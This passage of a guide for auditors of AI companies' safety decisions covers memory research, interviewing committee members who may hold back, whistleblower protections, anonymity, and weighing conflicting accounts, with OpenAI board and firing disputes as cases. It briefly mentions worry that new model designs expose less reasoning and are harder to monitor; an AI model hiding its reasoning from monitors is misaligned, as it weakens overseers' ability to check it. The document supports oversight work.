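The students in that experiment correctly remembered who had said something about 96% of the time for conversations they had taken part in, and 90% of the time for those they had overheard. But they had only two speakers to choose from, and the conversations had just taken place.

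People often forget who said something faster than they forget what was said. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin explain that people then work out the speaker by combining what they still remember with assumptions about who is likely to have said it. In one experiment, people were more likely to attribute statements about the law to a lawyer than to a doctor. Members of a safety committee may similarly attribute a policy adviser's warning about hacking to the head of security. People also sometimes claim another person's remark as their own, an error called cryptomnesia. Dean made the reverse mistake when he attributed his own mention of the former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover to Nixon.

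Exact words are harder to recall than the gist, although people may recognize wording they can't recall. Hjelmquist (1984) found that people could tell an exact transcript of a conversation from a paraphrase. So a member who cannot quote an objection may still recognize its wording in a draft of the minutes.

An Australian judge, quoted in the NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence*, concluded that a witness who remembers only the gist of a conversation should give the evidence in reported speech and not as dialogue. Auditors can follow the same rule in their notes. Writing "The member recalled opposing internal use" is safer than recording a quotation that the member reconstructed for the interview.

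### How worried members remember being

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. It also affects people's memory of their own forecasts, as Fischhoff and Beyth showed in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974). Before Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the probability of outcomes such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates.

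Three to six months after estimating the probabilities of events, 84% of participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Bernstein et al. (2016) give the example of people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely and later recalled thinking it likely.

The 84% is the share of people who showed the bias, not how far their memories had moved. The average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are the same size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that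 the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Meuer (2022) still described the bias as a robust finding.

An effect of that size probably won't make a member who was calm remember predicting disaster. But it could make one who was slightly worried remember being worried, and an audit may depend on that difference. The direction of the error depends on the outcome. If a member privately put the chance of a monitoring failure at 10%, they may remember 20% after a break-in, or 5% after a year without incident. Neither answer has to be dishonest, since Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that the effect may come mainly from how people think rather than what they want to believe. They also found that it varies with people's familiarity with the task, so it may be different in experts.

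Dean's account of a warning he never gave Nixon fits this pattern, although it also made him look better. To find out how worried a member was, an auditor should look for a forecast or a message from before the release.

### When members have talked to each other

By the time they are interviewed, most committee members have discussed the decision with colleagues, prepared with lawyers, and perhaps read about it in the press, all of which can change what they remember. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) tested the effect of discussion by showing the two people in each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details missing from the other. Some pairs then discussed the event before each person took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they had only heard from their partner. Older adults were no more susceptible than younger ones.

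People also pick up false memories from each other outside the laboratory. Three employees of a rental company met Timothy McVeigh when he hired the truck he used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. At first, only one remembered an accomplice, but after the three had talked, the other two did too. The FBI eventually concluded that the first employee had been thinking of a different customer.

Psychologists call this "social contagion". *Memory's Malleability* (2012) traces the research back to Elizabeth Loftus, who showed people slides of a traffic accident and then gave them a description that contradicted some of what they had seen. Discussion can also make people forget. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite a study of memories of the September 11 attacks, in which talking about some parts of the experience made the other parts harder to recall. A lawyer who takes members through a timeline of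 the tests may therefore unintentionally make it harder for them to recall an objection that is not on it.

Three members who agree about a meeting may count as only one source, but agreement alone doesn't prove that they influenced each other. In the 2024 experiment, speakers recalled 30% of ideas, their partners 23% and overhearers 12%. If their memories were independent, all three would have recalled the same idea about 0.8% of the time (0.30 × 0.23 × 0.12). They did so 2.9% of the time, presumably in part because some ideas are more memorable for everyone. So it is unsurprising if members independently remember the same shouting match, but if they all remember the same minor detail, the auditor should find out what they have read and whom they have talked to.

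### Confidence and consistency

A witness's confidence can indicate accuracy when they first recall an event. People tend to hedge or hesitate when they are wrong, and as details fade they leave out the ones they no longer trust. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin say this is why accounts stay accurate over time even as they become less complete. But they warn that each round of questioning can alter a memory and disrupt the link between confidence and accuracy.

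The clearest demonstrations that feedback can distort people's accounts come from studies of memory for faces rather than conversations. In a 1998 experiment, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked people to identify a culprit from photographs that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. People who were then told they had identified the suspect reported having been more certain and having had a better view than people who were told nothing. Confirmation from a colleague may have a similar effect on a committee member's account of a meeting.

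Dean's testimony shows how questioning can make a witness's account more definite. Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words on September 15. Dean first said he could not recall whether Nixon had made one of the remarks. Baker kept asking, and Dean offered a compliment from Nixon and agreed that it was "close to the exact language". The transcript of the opening conversation contains nothing like it. Neisser thought the tough questioning may even have made Dean more credible.

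Inconsistency is a more useful warning sign. Stanley and Benjamin (2016) found that details which appear in only some of a witness's accounts are more likely to be wrong. Inconsistent witnesses were also less accurate about the details they repeated every time. An auditor who has a member's deposition and an earlier interview can check them for inconsistencies. But an account may be consistent because the member has rehearsed it. When Dean answered Baker, he seemed to be remembering his prepared statement from a few days before.

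### People with a stake in the decision

Most of these experiments used students or staged events, and the participants had nothing at stake. Committee members are experts discussing their own work, which should help them follow and remember the arguments, but they also have reputations to protect.

Chief executives are a closer comparison. Golden (1992), in *The past is the past or is it*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases, the later account did not match the earlier report. Golden could not tell whether the executives had forgotten or wanted to look good. But Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined the study and concluded that such accounts are usable if the questions used to collect them are reliable enough. This gives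 auditors a reason to ask about specific, checkable matters rather than "the strategy" or "the mood".

The closest comparison may be ExComm, the group that advised President John F. Kennedy during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Its members were senior people making a dangerous decision under time pressure, and the president taped many of the meetings. His brother Robert, the attorney general, described them in a memoir, *Thirteen Days*. The historian Sheldon Stern compared the book with the tapes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*.

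| Robert Kennedy's account | Stern's findings from the tapes |
|---|---|
| He supported a blockade | He kept pressing for an invasion |
| Secretary of State Dean Rusk often could not attend | Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
| In the first five days, the group spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else | Kennedy did raise the issue, but it did not dominate |
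| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara became the blockade's strongest advocate | McNamara continued to call for an invasion |

Stern suspects that Kennedy shaped the story on purpose, so the memoir can't show how much an honest member would misremember. But it does show why it's worth checking easily verified claims first, such as Rusk's attendance. An auditor who found that Kennedy got this wrong would have good reason to check what he wrote about everyone's positions.

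### How far to trust each kind of claim

The ratings in this table are judgments based on that evidence. For example, none of the experiments tested memory for committee votes, so the rating for votes relies on the general finding that people remember the gist and forget the details.

| A member's claim | How far to trust it without corroboration | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We voted to approve" | Fairly far for the result, less for who voted which way | The result is the gist, and members lived with its consequences |
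| "I objected" | Fairly far that the member had doubts at some point, not far that they voiced them at that meeting | Dean remembered a warning he never gave |
| "The head of security objected" | Some way for the substance, less for the name | People forget sources quickly and fill in the likely speaker |
| "Nobody objected" | Hardly at all | People forget most of what they hear |
| "Her exact words were..." | Hardly at all, unless she used the phrase often | Even Dean changed the wording of his own "cancer" remark |
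| "We approved it because the tests were clean" | Some way as a regular theme of the committee's discussions, not far as the reason for one decision | People mistake their own inferences for things somebody said |
| "The warning came before the vote" | Not far | Dean moved remarks by eight days |
| "I was very worried" | Hardly at all once the outcome is known | Hindsight bias |

Age may affect how well people remember the order of events. Baycrest, the research center behind the art tour study, reported that older adults in a companion study were less likely than younger ones to remember the true sequence.

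Notes that a member wrote and has kept can raise any of these ratings. In the 2023 experiment, notes written straight after a conversation were 91% accurate but covered only 24% of its ideas (Somers, 2023, *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*). A week later, the note-takers recalled 46% of what they had written down and 9% of the rest. Some of that gap probably arose because they had written down the most memorable parts.

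Notes also tend to leave out the writer's side of the conversation. Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared experienced child abuse investigators' supposedly verbatim notes with audio recordings. The notes omitted 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the investigators said. A committee member's notes may likewise record that the test team called the monitoring adequate but omit the question that prompted the answer.

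## Interviewing members who have reasons to hold back

Members who remember a deliberation well may still hold back from an auditor because they own shares in the company, feel loyal to a colleague who made a mistake, or worry about who will read the notes. Careful timing and wording of interview questions help members remember accurately, but their willingness to talk depends more on who is in the room, what the company has promised in writing, and whether colleagues could work out who said what.

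### Whom to interview, and in what order

The auditor should draw up the list of interviewees from calendars, version histories and comments on drafts, because a list from management may leave out the people who objected. The auditor's list will normally include every committee member, the secretary, the staff who ran the tests and wrote the papers, and the executive who made the decision. It should also include people who have since left. They may need time to find out what their exit agreements allow, so it makes sense to contact them first.

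Everyone should give an account early, before memories fade and colleagues compare notes. But it also helps to hear from the staff who prepared the papers before questioning the chair, because the staff know which results existed and which ones they cut from the slides. Auditors can do both by holding two rounds of interviews.

In the first round, the auditor asks each person for a short account without showing any documents. Two interviewers can finish ten 45-minute interviews in a day. In the second round, the auditor holds longer interviews about the documents, first with the staff who wrote the papers, then with the secretary and the ordinary members, and last with the chair and the executive. The executive will have had the most time to hear what others said, but the auditor can compare the executive's later answers with their first account.

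If the first round of interviews can't happen quickly, the auditor can send everyone the same written form on the same day. Psychologists have developed such a form for witnesses, called the self-administered interview. Horry et al. (2020) note that witnesses who use it report more correct details and usually more incorrect ones too. The auditor should ask each member whether anyone helped them fill in the form.

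The auditor should interview members separately, since discussion can change what they remember and few will contradict the chair in person. The auditor can ask them not to discuss the meeting with each other until the first round of interviews is over, but must make clear that they can still talk to a lawyer or a regulator.

### The cognitive interview

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help police get fuller accounts from witnesses. An auditor could adapt it to a committee meeting as follows:

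1. Explain that the member was there and the auditor was not, so the member should do most of the talking.
2. Ask the member to picture the setting, such as where they sat, what was on the screen and what else they were working on that week.
3. Ask for everything they remember, even fragments that seem unimportant, and do not interrupt.
4. Follow up with open questions on each topic, in the order in which the member raised them.
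5. Ask them to go through the meeting again in a different order, for example backwards from the decision.

The original method also asks witnesses to describe the event from another person's point of view. This step is best left out here, because a member asked what the head of security saw may start guessing what the head of security thought.

Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, combined the results of 25 years of research on the method. Compared with other interviews, it increased correct details by 1.20 standard deviations, so the average person interviewed this way gave more correct details than about 88% of the comparison group. Errors rose by only 0.24 standard deviations. People were no more likely to invent details, and older adults benefited more than younger ones.

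An earlier meta-analysis from 1999, *The cognitive interview*, covered 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. It found that cognitive interviews produced more correct details than standard ones (an effect size of 0.87) and slightly more errors (0.28). The share of details that were correct was similar, at 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for standard ones. At those rates, if a standard interview produced 40 details and a cognitive interview produced 60, about 33 and 51 of them would be correct. The auditor would gain 18 correct details but have two more errors to catch.

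Horry et al. suggest that people make more errors because they lower their threshold for reporting a memory. An auditor who asks for "everything" should therefore also ask how sure the member is of each important detail and write down the answer in the member's own words.

Most of this research used films or staged events, and the witnesses had no reason to hide anything. The method helps a cooperative member remember more, but it won't make a member mention an argument with the chief executive that they have decided to keep quiet about.

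### Moving on to the documents

Free recall comes first because once a member has seen the minutes, neither the member nor the auditor can easily tell which details came from memory. In the second round, the auditor shows the documents one at a time, in chronological order, with drafts before final versions. For each one, the auditor asks whether the member saw it at the time and whether it changes their account. The auditor should not reveal what other interviewees have said.

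An auditor who knows the file can reveal the expected answer without meaning to. If the team is large enough, a colleague who knows only the model's name and the date of the meeting can conduct the first round of interviews.

| Better question | Question to avoid | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you remember, starting from when you got the papers?" | "Did you discuss the gap in monitoring?" | The second tells the member that there was a gap |
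| "What would you have changed about the release?" | "Did you object?" | A member with doubts can truthfully answer "no" to the second |
| "When did you first hear the launch date?" | "Did you feel pressure to approve?" | The auditor can check a date |
| "Did you write down any estimate of the risk?" | "How worried were you?" | The outcome affects how worried people remember being |
| "Did you hear that yourself, or did someone tell you?" | "The others say the chair cut you off. Is that right?" | The second reveals other accounts and invites agreement |

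At the end of an interview, the auditor can usefully ask what questions they missed and who else might know. The answers may lead to people who aren't named in any official document.

### Recording and confirming the account

An audio recording is the most accurate record and captures the auditor's questions as well as the answers. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Some members will refuse, or will say less while being recorded. In that case, one person should ask the questions while another writes down the questions and answers as fully as possible.

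The auditor should write up the interview the same day and let the member check it within a few days. The write-up should separate what the member recalled unaided, what they added after seeing documents, and what they corrected later. If the member changes "I opposed the release" to "I raised some questions about the release", the auditor should keep both versions and ask what prompted the change. The member may have remembered better, or may have changed the wording on a lawyer's advice.

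### Why members hold back

Homewood and colleagues divide the causes of self-censorship into psychological, organizational and legal ones. Staff may fear retaliation from colleagues or managers, or believe that speaking up won't change anything. They also want to keep well-paid jobs, and many hold shares. A member who admits that the committee approved a model carelessly may therefore reduce the value of their own shares. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were dishonest as a group when they shared the reward, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect.

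People who leave a company are not always free to talk about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. An auditor should ask every interviewee, including former staff, what shares they hold and what agreements they have signed.

Loyalty is hard to separate from self-interest. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign. Some signers admired Altman, while others may have worried about their shares or about being the only person on their team who hadn't signed. An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators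 information confidentially. So even if few employees complained to the investigators, many more may have had complaints.

Members may also fear that their answers will be used against them in court. Admitting that they knew about a danger the company did nothing about could help someone prove negligence. Members should be free to bring their own lawyer, but the company's lawyer represents the company, not them. American lawyers usually explain this before an internal interview in an "Upjohn warning", named after the Supreme Court case on privilege. They add that the company alone can decide to pass on what the employee tells them. After hearing that, most people will choose their words carefully. If the company wants to protect legal advice, its lawyer can tell the member beforehand what to leave out and then wait outside.

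Many employees also don't know what their confidentiality agreements allow. Homewood and colleagues recommend that management explain employees' legal obligations and set clear expectations about what to share with reviewers. A short letter from the general counsel would do this well if it names the auditor, lists the subjects that staff may discuss, and confirms that discussing them does not breach any agreement.

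Homewood and colleagues also suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and bonuses for compliance. Bonuses could backfire in an audit because they give staff a reason to say they complied. Rewarding people for reporting problems would be safer. Encouragingly, research they cite found that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

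Former members may be freer to speak, but they can have their own reasons to give a slanted account. Some work for a rival or are suing the company, and others want to show that they were right. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of future superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. An auditor shouldn't dismiss his account for that reason, but should concentrate on the parts that records can confirm. For instance, Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. An auditor could check allocation logs to see how much the team received.

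### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR. The firings therefore affect how safe other employees feel answering an auditor's questions.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, researchers inside and outside the AI companies worried that new model designs would write down fewer of their reasoning steps and so be harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included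 the company's chief scientist, and by August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he shared their proposal with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it, and that he shared no company secrets.

METR hired Greenblatt to help analyze the logs from the Hugging Face break-in. The scope of METR's work caused friction within OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

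On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

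They published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on October 8, and the company replied the next day. This table compares the two accounts.

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described | A pretext for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders |
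| Contact with outsiders | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job; Balesni removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Signal | Its use wasn't approved, but was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says it was the reason she was given; she had asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
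| Explanation | The company generally keeps employment matters private | Nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire employees for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

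The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the larger breach it says it found, and the researchers' claim about its motive rests mainly on the timing and on what managers told them in person. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can find a real violation and be glad of a reason to dismiss a critic. An auditor would want to see the messaging policy in force that summer, Balesni's authorization to speak to Greenblatt, and the internal document recommending the dismissals, and to know whether OpenAI had punished other employees for using Signal.

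Wang said OpenAI had pushed out others in suspicious circumstances before. In April 2024, the company fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That dispute was similar, but it doesn't prove a pattern of retaliation.

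### What the dismissals may do to interviews

The researchers warned in their letter, quoted by Financial Express, that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and no longer knew what outside work the company allowed. Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI staff were now afraid to talk to third parties. This is secondhand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI says employees debate safety every day, often very critically.

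Still, the dismissals could discourage people from talking even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer deciding whether to talk to an outside assessor knows that the company fired its own contact for METR, but not exactly what he did wrong, so the safest choice is to say less than the rules allow. OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, announced six weeks later, may reinforce that caution. They limit which employees Apollo Research can talk to freely and bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

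Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Until they do, an assessor can reduce the risk to interviewees by getting written permission for each conversation and the subjects it will cover. The assessor should also avoid using personal phones and disappearing messages for the conversation. The company can read its own Slack, so a private room on the premises is usually better than any of these.

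If nobody at OpenAI mentions a safety concern in an interview after October 1, that is weaker evidence that nobody has one than it would have been in August. An auditor can compare those interviews with messages sent before the dismissals and with the accounts of people who had already left.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, as lawmakers passed it, protect whistleblowers in almost the same words. Both cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the AI law itself. The company may not retaliate against the employee for reporting this to certain people, or use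 a contract to prevent the report, but neither text expressly includes outside auditors among those people.

| Who hears the concern | Do these laws protect a covered employee? |
|---|---|
| State attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| The employee's manager | Yes |
| Internal auditor | Probably, if the auditor is also a covered employee with authority to investigate |
| Outside auditor or embedded assessor | Not expressly |
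| Journalist | Not expressly |

Many answers that matter to an audit would not qualify anyway. For example, "We only had an hour to read the papers" doesn't by itself show a specific danger to the public, though it could be evidence of a violation if the company promised members more time in its published framework.

Some committee members also fall outside the definition of an employee. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who work for the company probably qualify, because they assess these risks, but outside directors on the Safety and Security Committee probably don't. It is unclear whether someone who has left counts as an employee.

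Employees have a stronger remedy in California, where they can sue. If they show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Illinois bill gives individuals no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine. An employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the bill leaves in place.

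U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to regulators, Congress or people in the company with the power to act. A private auditor does not clearly fit any of these groups.

A company can fill this gap itself by promising in writing to treat truthful answers to the auditor as protected reports. An existing policy may not be enough. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith, but tells them to use the channels it lists. The dispute over Signal shows why the auditor should be on that list. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies, so an auditor can remind interviewees of both.

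AIWI, which advises people in AI companies who are thinking of raising concerns, warns that doing so internally can be risky. It cites research showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that going to a regulator is safer, because it would be high anyway if nearly everyone reports internally first.

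Both state laws also require large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates and normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An auditor should ask for any reports about the release, because they may contain objections that nobody will repeat in an interview.

### Anonymity in a committee of five

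Auditors often promise anonymity when they mean confidentiality. In a confidential interview, the auditor knows who gave which answer but promises not to tell, whereas in an anonymous survey even the auditor does not know. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews that are "credibly anonymous", which is difficult in a small committee.

Details that seem harmless on their own can together identify the member who raised a concern. Suppose an auditor reports that one of five members thought the cybersecurity tests were too easy. A colleague guessing at random would have a one-in-five chance of naming the right person. If the auditor adds that the member joined by video, and only two did, the chance rises to one in two. If the auditor also mentions that the member had read the test logs, everyone on the committee may know who it was.

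Colleagues can also identify someone by elimination. If four of the five members tell the chair that they didn't criticize the tests, the chair knows who did. A unanimous finding, such as "All five members said they had too little time," reveals what every member said even though it names no one. And if the auditor spent 30 minutes with each of four members and three hours with the fifth, colleagues may be able to identify the source from the calendar before the report is out.

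An anonymous survey of five people has the same weakness, and the auditor can't ask the dissenter a follow-up question. Surveying the 40 people who worked on the release protects respondents better, but the result no longer shows what the committee thought.

An auditor can often best protect a member who speaks in confidence by finding a document that proves the same point and citing that instead. If the test logs show that the tests were easy, the report doesn't need the member's opinion. Otherwise, the auditor can attribute the remark to "a person involved in the release", provided that enough people fit the description. The auditor can also protect the member by paraphrasing distinctive wording, scheduling interviews of equal length, and letting the member read the passage before anyone else sees it.

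When a report is vague to protect a source, readers can't judge whether the source had a grudge, and an executive accused of ignoring a warning may not be able to respond without knowing roughly when and how it was given. If the auditor can't be fair to the executive without exposing the source, the source should decide whether to take that risk. If the source refuses, the auditor can use the remark as a lead but should not publish it as a finding.

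Before the interview, the auditor should tell the member, "I won't name you, but your colleagues may guess, and a court could order me to hand over my notes." Some members will say less after hearing this, and others may trust the auditor more, but none will have relied on a promise the auditor couldn't keep.

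## When records and members' accounts conflict

An auditor may have minutes that record a review, a member who insists there wasn't one, and a colleague who thinks it happened in a different month. Testing each claim in these accounts separately is safer than believing everything the most credible person said, because a witness can be right about a conversation and wrong about its outcome.

### Four steps for reconciling accounts

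The auditor starts by putting all the evidence on one timeline. Each entry lists the date of the event, the date someone described it, the source's name, and how the source knew. The two dates distinguish records made at the time from later accounts. Entries that contradict each other should stay side by side, because merging them into one story too early hides the conflict.

The next step is to check whether the sources are independent by tracing each claim back to somebody who saw or heard the event. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's independent directors, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that Sam Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job at the startup investor Y Combinator for behavior similar to what the memo described. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, shows that Sutskever heard this from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer,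 who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. A director who repeated the story after reading the memo would have been the fourth person to tell it, but would have added no evidence.

For each version of events, the auditor then lists the documents that should exist if it is true. If a panel reviewed a model, there should be an invitation, some papers and a message announcing the result. If an executive told staff to skip the review, whoever was preparing the papers probably wrote to somebody to ask why. It is best to write these lists before searching, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that a missing document was never likely to exist.

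Finally, the auditor looks for evidence against the account they favor, which includes asking the person accused to respond. OpenAI's directors didn't do this before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been allowed to tell his side, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever had worried that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". That is a good reason to question Altman last, but it doesn't explain why Sutskever never spoke to the other people his memo named. When a lawyer asked him about this, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

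### How much a second witness adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a committee skipped a review, and the company has skipped about one review in five. The starting probability that the committee skipped it is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the committee skipped the review than if it held one.

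The record of the review is missing, and two people say the committee skipped the review. Suppose that 90% of skipped reviews have no record, and that the company has lost the records of 10% of the reviews it held. The missing record is then 9 times as likely if the committee skipped the review as if it held it. Each person's statement is 3 times as likely if the committee skipped the review.

| Evidence | Odds that the committee skipped the review | Probability |
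|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.25 | 20% |
| Add the missing record (× 9) | 2.25 | 69% |
| Add one witness (× 3) | 6.75 | 87% |
| Add another, independent witness (× 3) | 20.25 | 95% |
| Instead, add a witness who only repeats the other (× 1) | 6.75 | 87% |

The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 20.25 give 20.25 / 21.25, or about 95%. Going from 87% to 95% reduces the chance of being wrong from about one in 8 to about one in 21.

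The witnesses' accounts also have to be independent of the record. If both witnesses' only reason for believing the committee skipped the review is that they couldn't find a record of it, the auditor has counted the same missing record three times, and the right answer is 69%.

Suppose two independent witnesses say a review never took place, and the auditor is 95% confident that they are right. The auditor then finds a calendar entry for the review, with the right people invited, and judges such an entry 5 times as likely if the review took place. This divides the odds that there was no review by 5, which lowers the probability from 95% to about 80%.

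Nobody can measure these factors precisely, so a figure like 87% doesn't belong in an audit report. The calculation is useful for finding out which assumption the conclusion depends on.

### Three disputes about the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, the panel that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft, is a good test of the method because people have given conflicting accounts of it under oath. Most of the testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that before the trial, the judge said the case was partly about whether jurors would find the witnesses credible.

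The jurors never had to decide that, because on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, they found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and the court dismissed the claims as too late (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore settled none of the disputes below, and citing it as clearing Altman would be a mistake.

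The table sorts the evidence by type. Hearsay here means a secondhand report of what somebody said, used as evidence that the statement was true. Besides Murati and Toner, the main witnesses are Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. Jason Kwon was OpenAI's top lawyer.

| | Legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 test in India | Approval of GPT-4 features |
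|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Altman falsely told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model from review | Microsoft tested the model before the safety board reviewed it, and Altman didn't tell directors | Altman told directors that the safety board had approved features it hadn't |
| Documented | Screenshots from Murati in Sutskever's memo | Possibly the internal documents behind a New Yorker article | The paperwork Toner asked for, as the press describes it |
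| Sworn recollection | Murati on what Altman told her | Campbell on the timing; McCauley on Altman's silence | McCauley, that it was a factor in the dismissal |
| Hearsay | What Kwon told Murati | What an employee told McCauley | Press accounts of what Altman told the directors |
| Reply | Altman regrets "misunderstandings" with the board | Microsoft's lawyers stressed that the company was absent from events at OpenAI | Altman disputes or doesn't recall several events in the New Yorker article |
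| What would settle it | Messages between Altman and the lawyers; the safety board's file on the model | Microsoft's launch log; the first message telling Altman about the test | A dated decision on each feature; minutes of the directors' meeting |

Lopatto reported that Altman, on the witness stand, expressed regret about "misunderstandings" in his relations with the directors in general. Musk's lawyers also cross-examined Altman on the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An auditor would need his answer to each accusation separately.

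### What the lawyers advised on GPT-4 Turbo

In a video deposition played in court on May 6, 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati also testified that she had checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarizes a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey in which the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to the legal department.

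Murati heard directly from Altman what he told her, but she relied on Kwon for what the lawyers had told Altman. She inferred her "no" by comparing the two men's statements. It may well be correct, but Kwon might have given Altman a casual answer that Altman took as a ruling, or Altman might have asked a different lawyer.

Zvi writes as if GPT-4 Turbo skipped the safety board's review, and adds that the decision "was not crazy". But when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the board, he said he didn't know. He also wasn't sure whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, but said that "back then, I thought I knew it."

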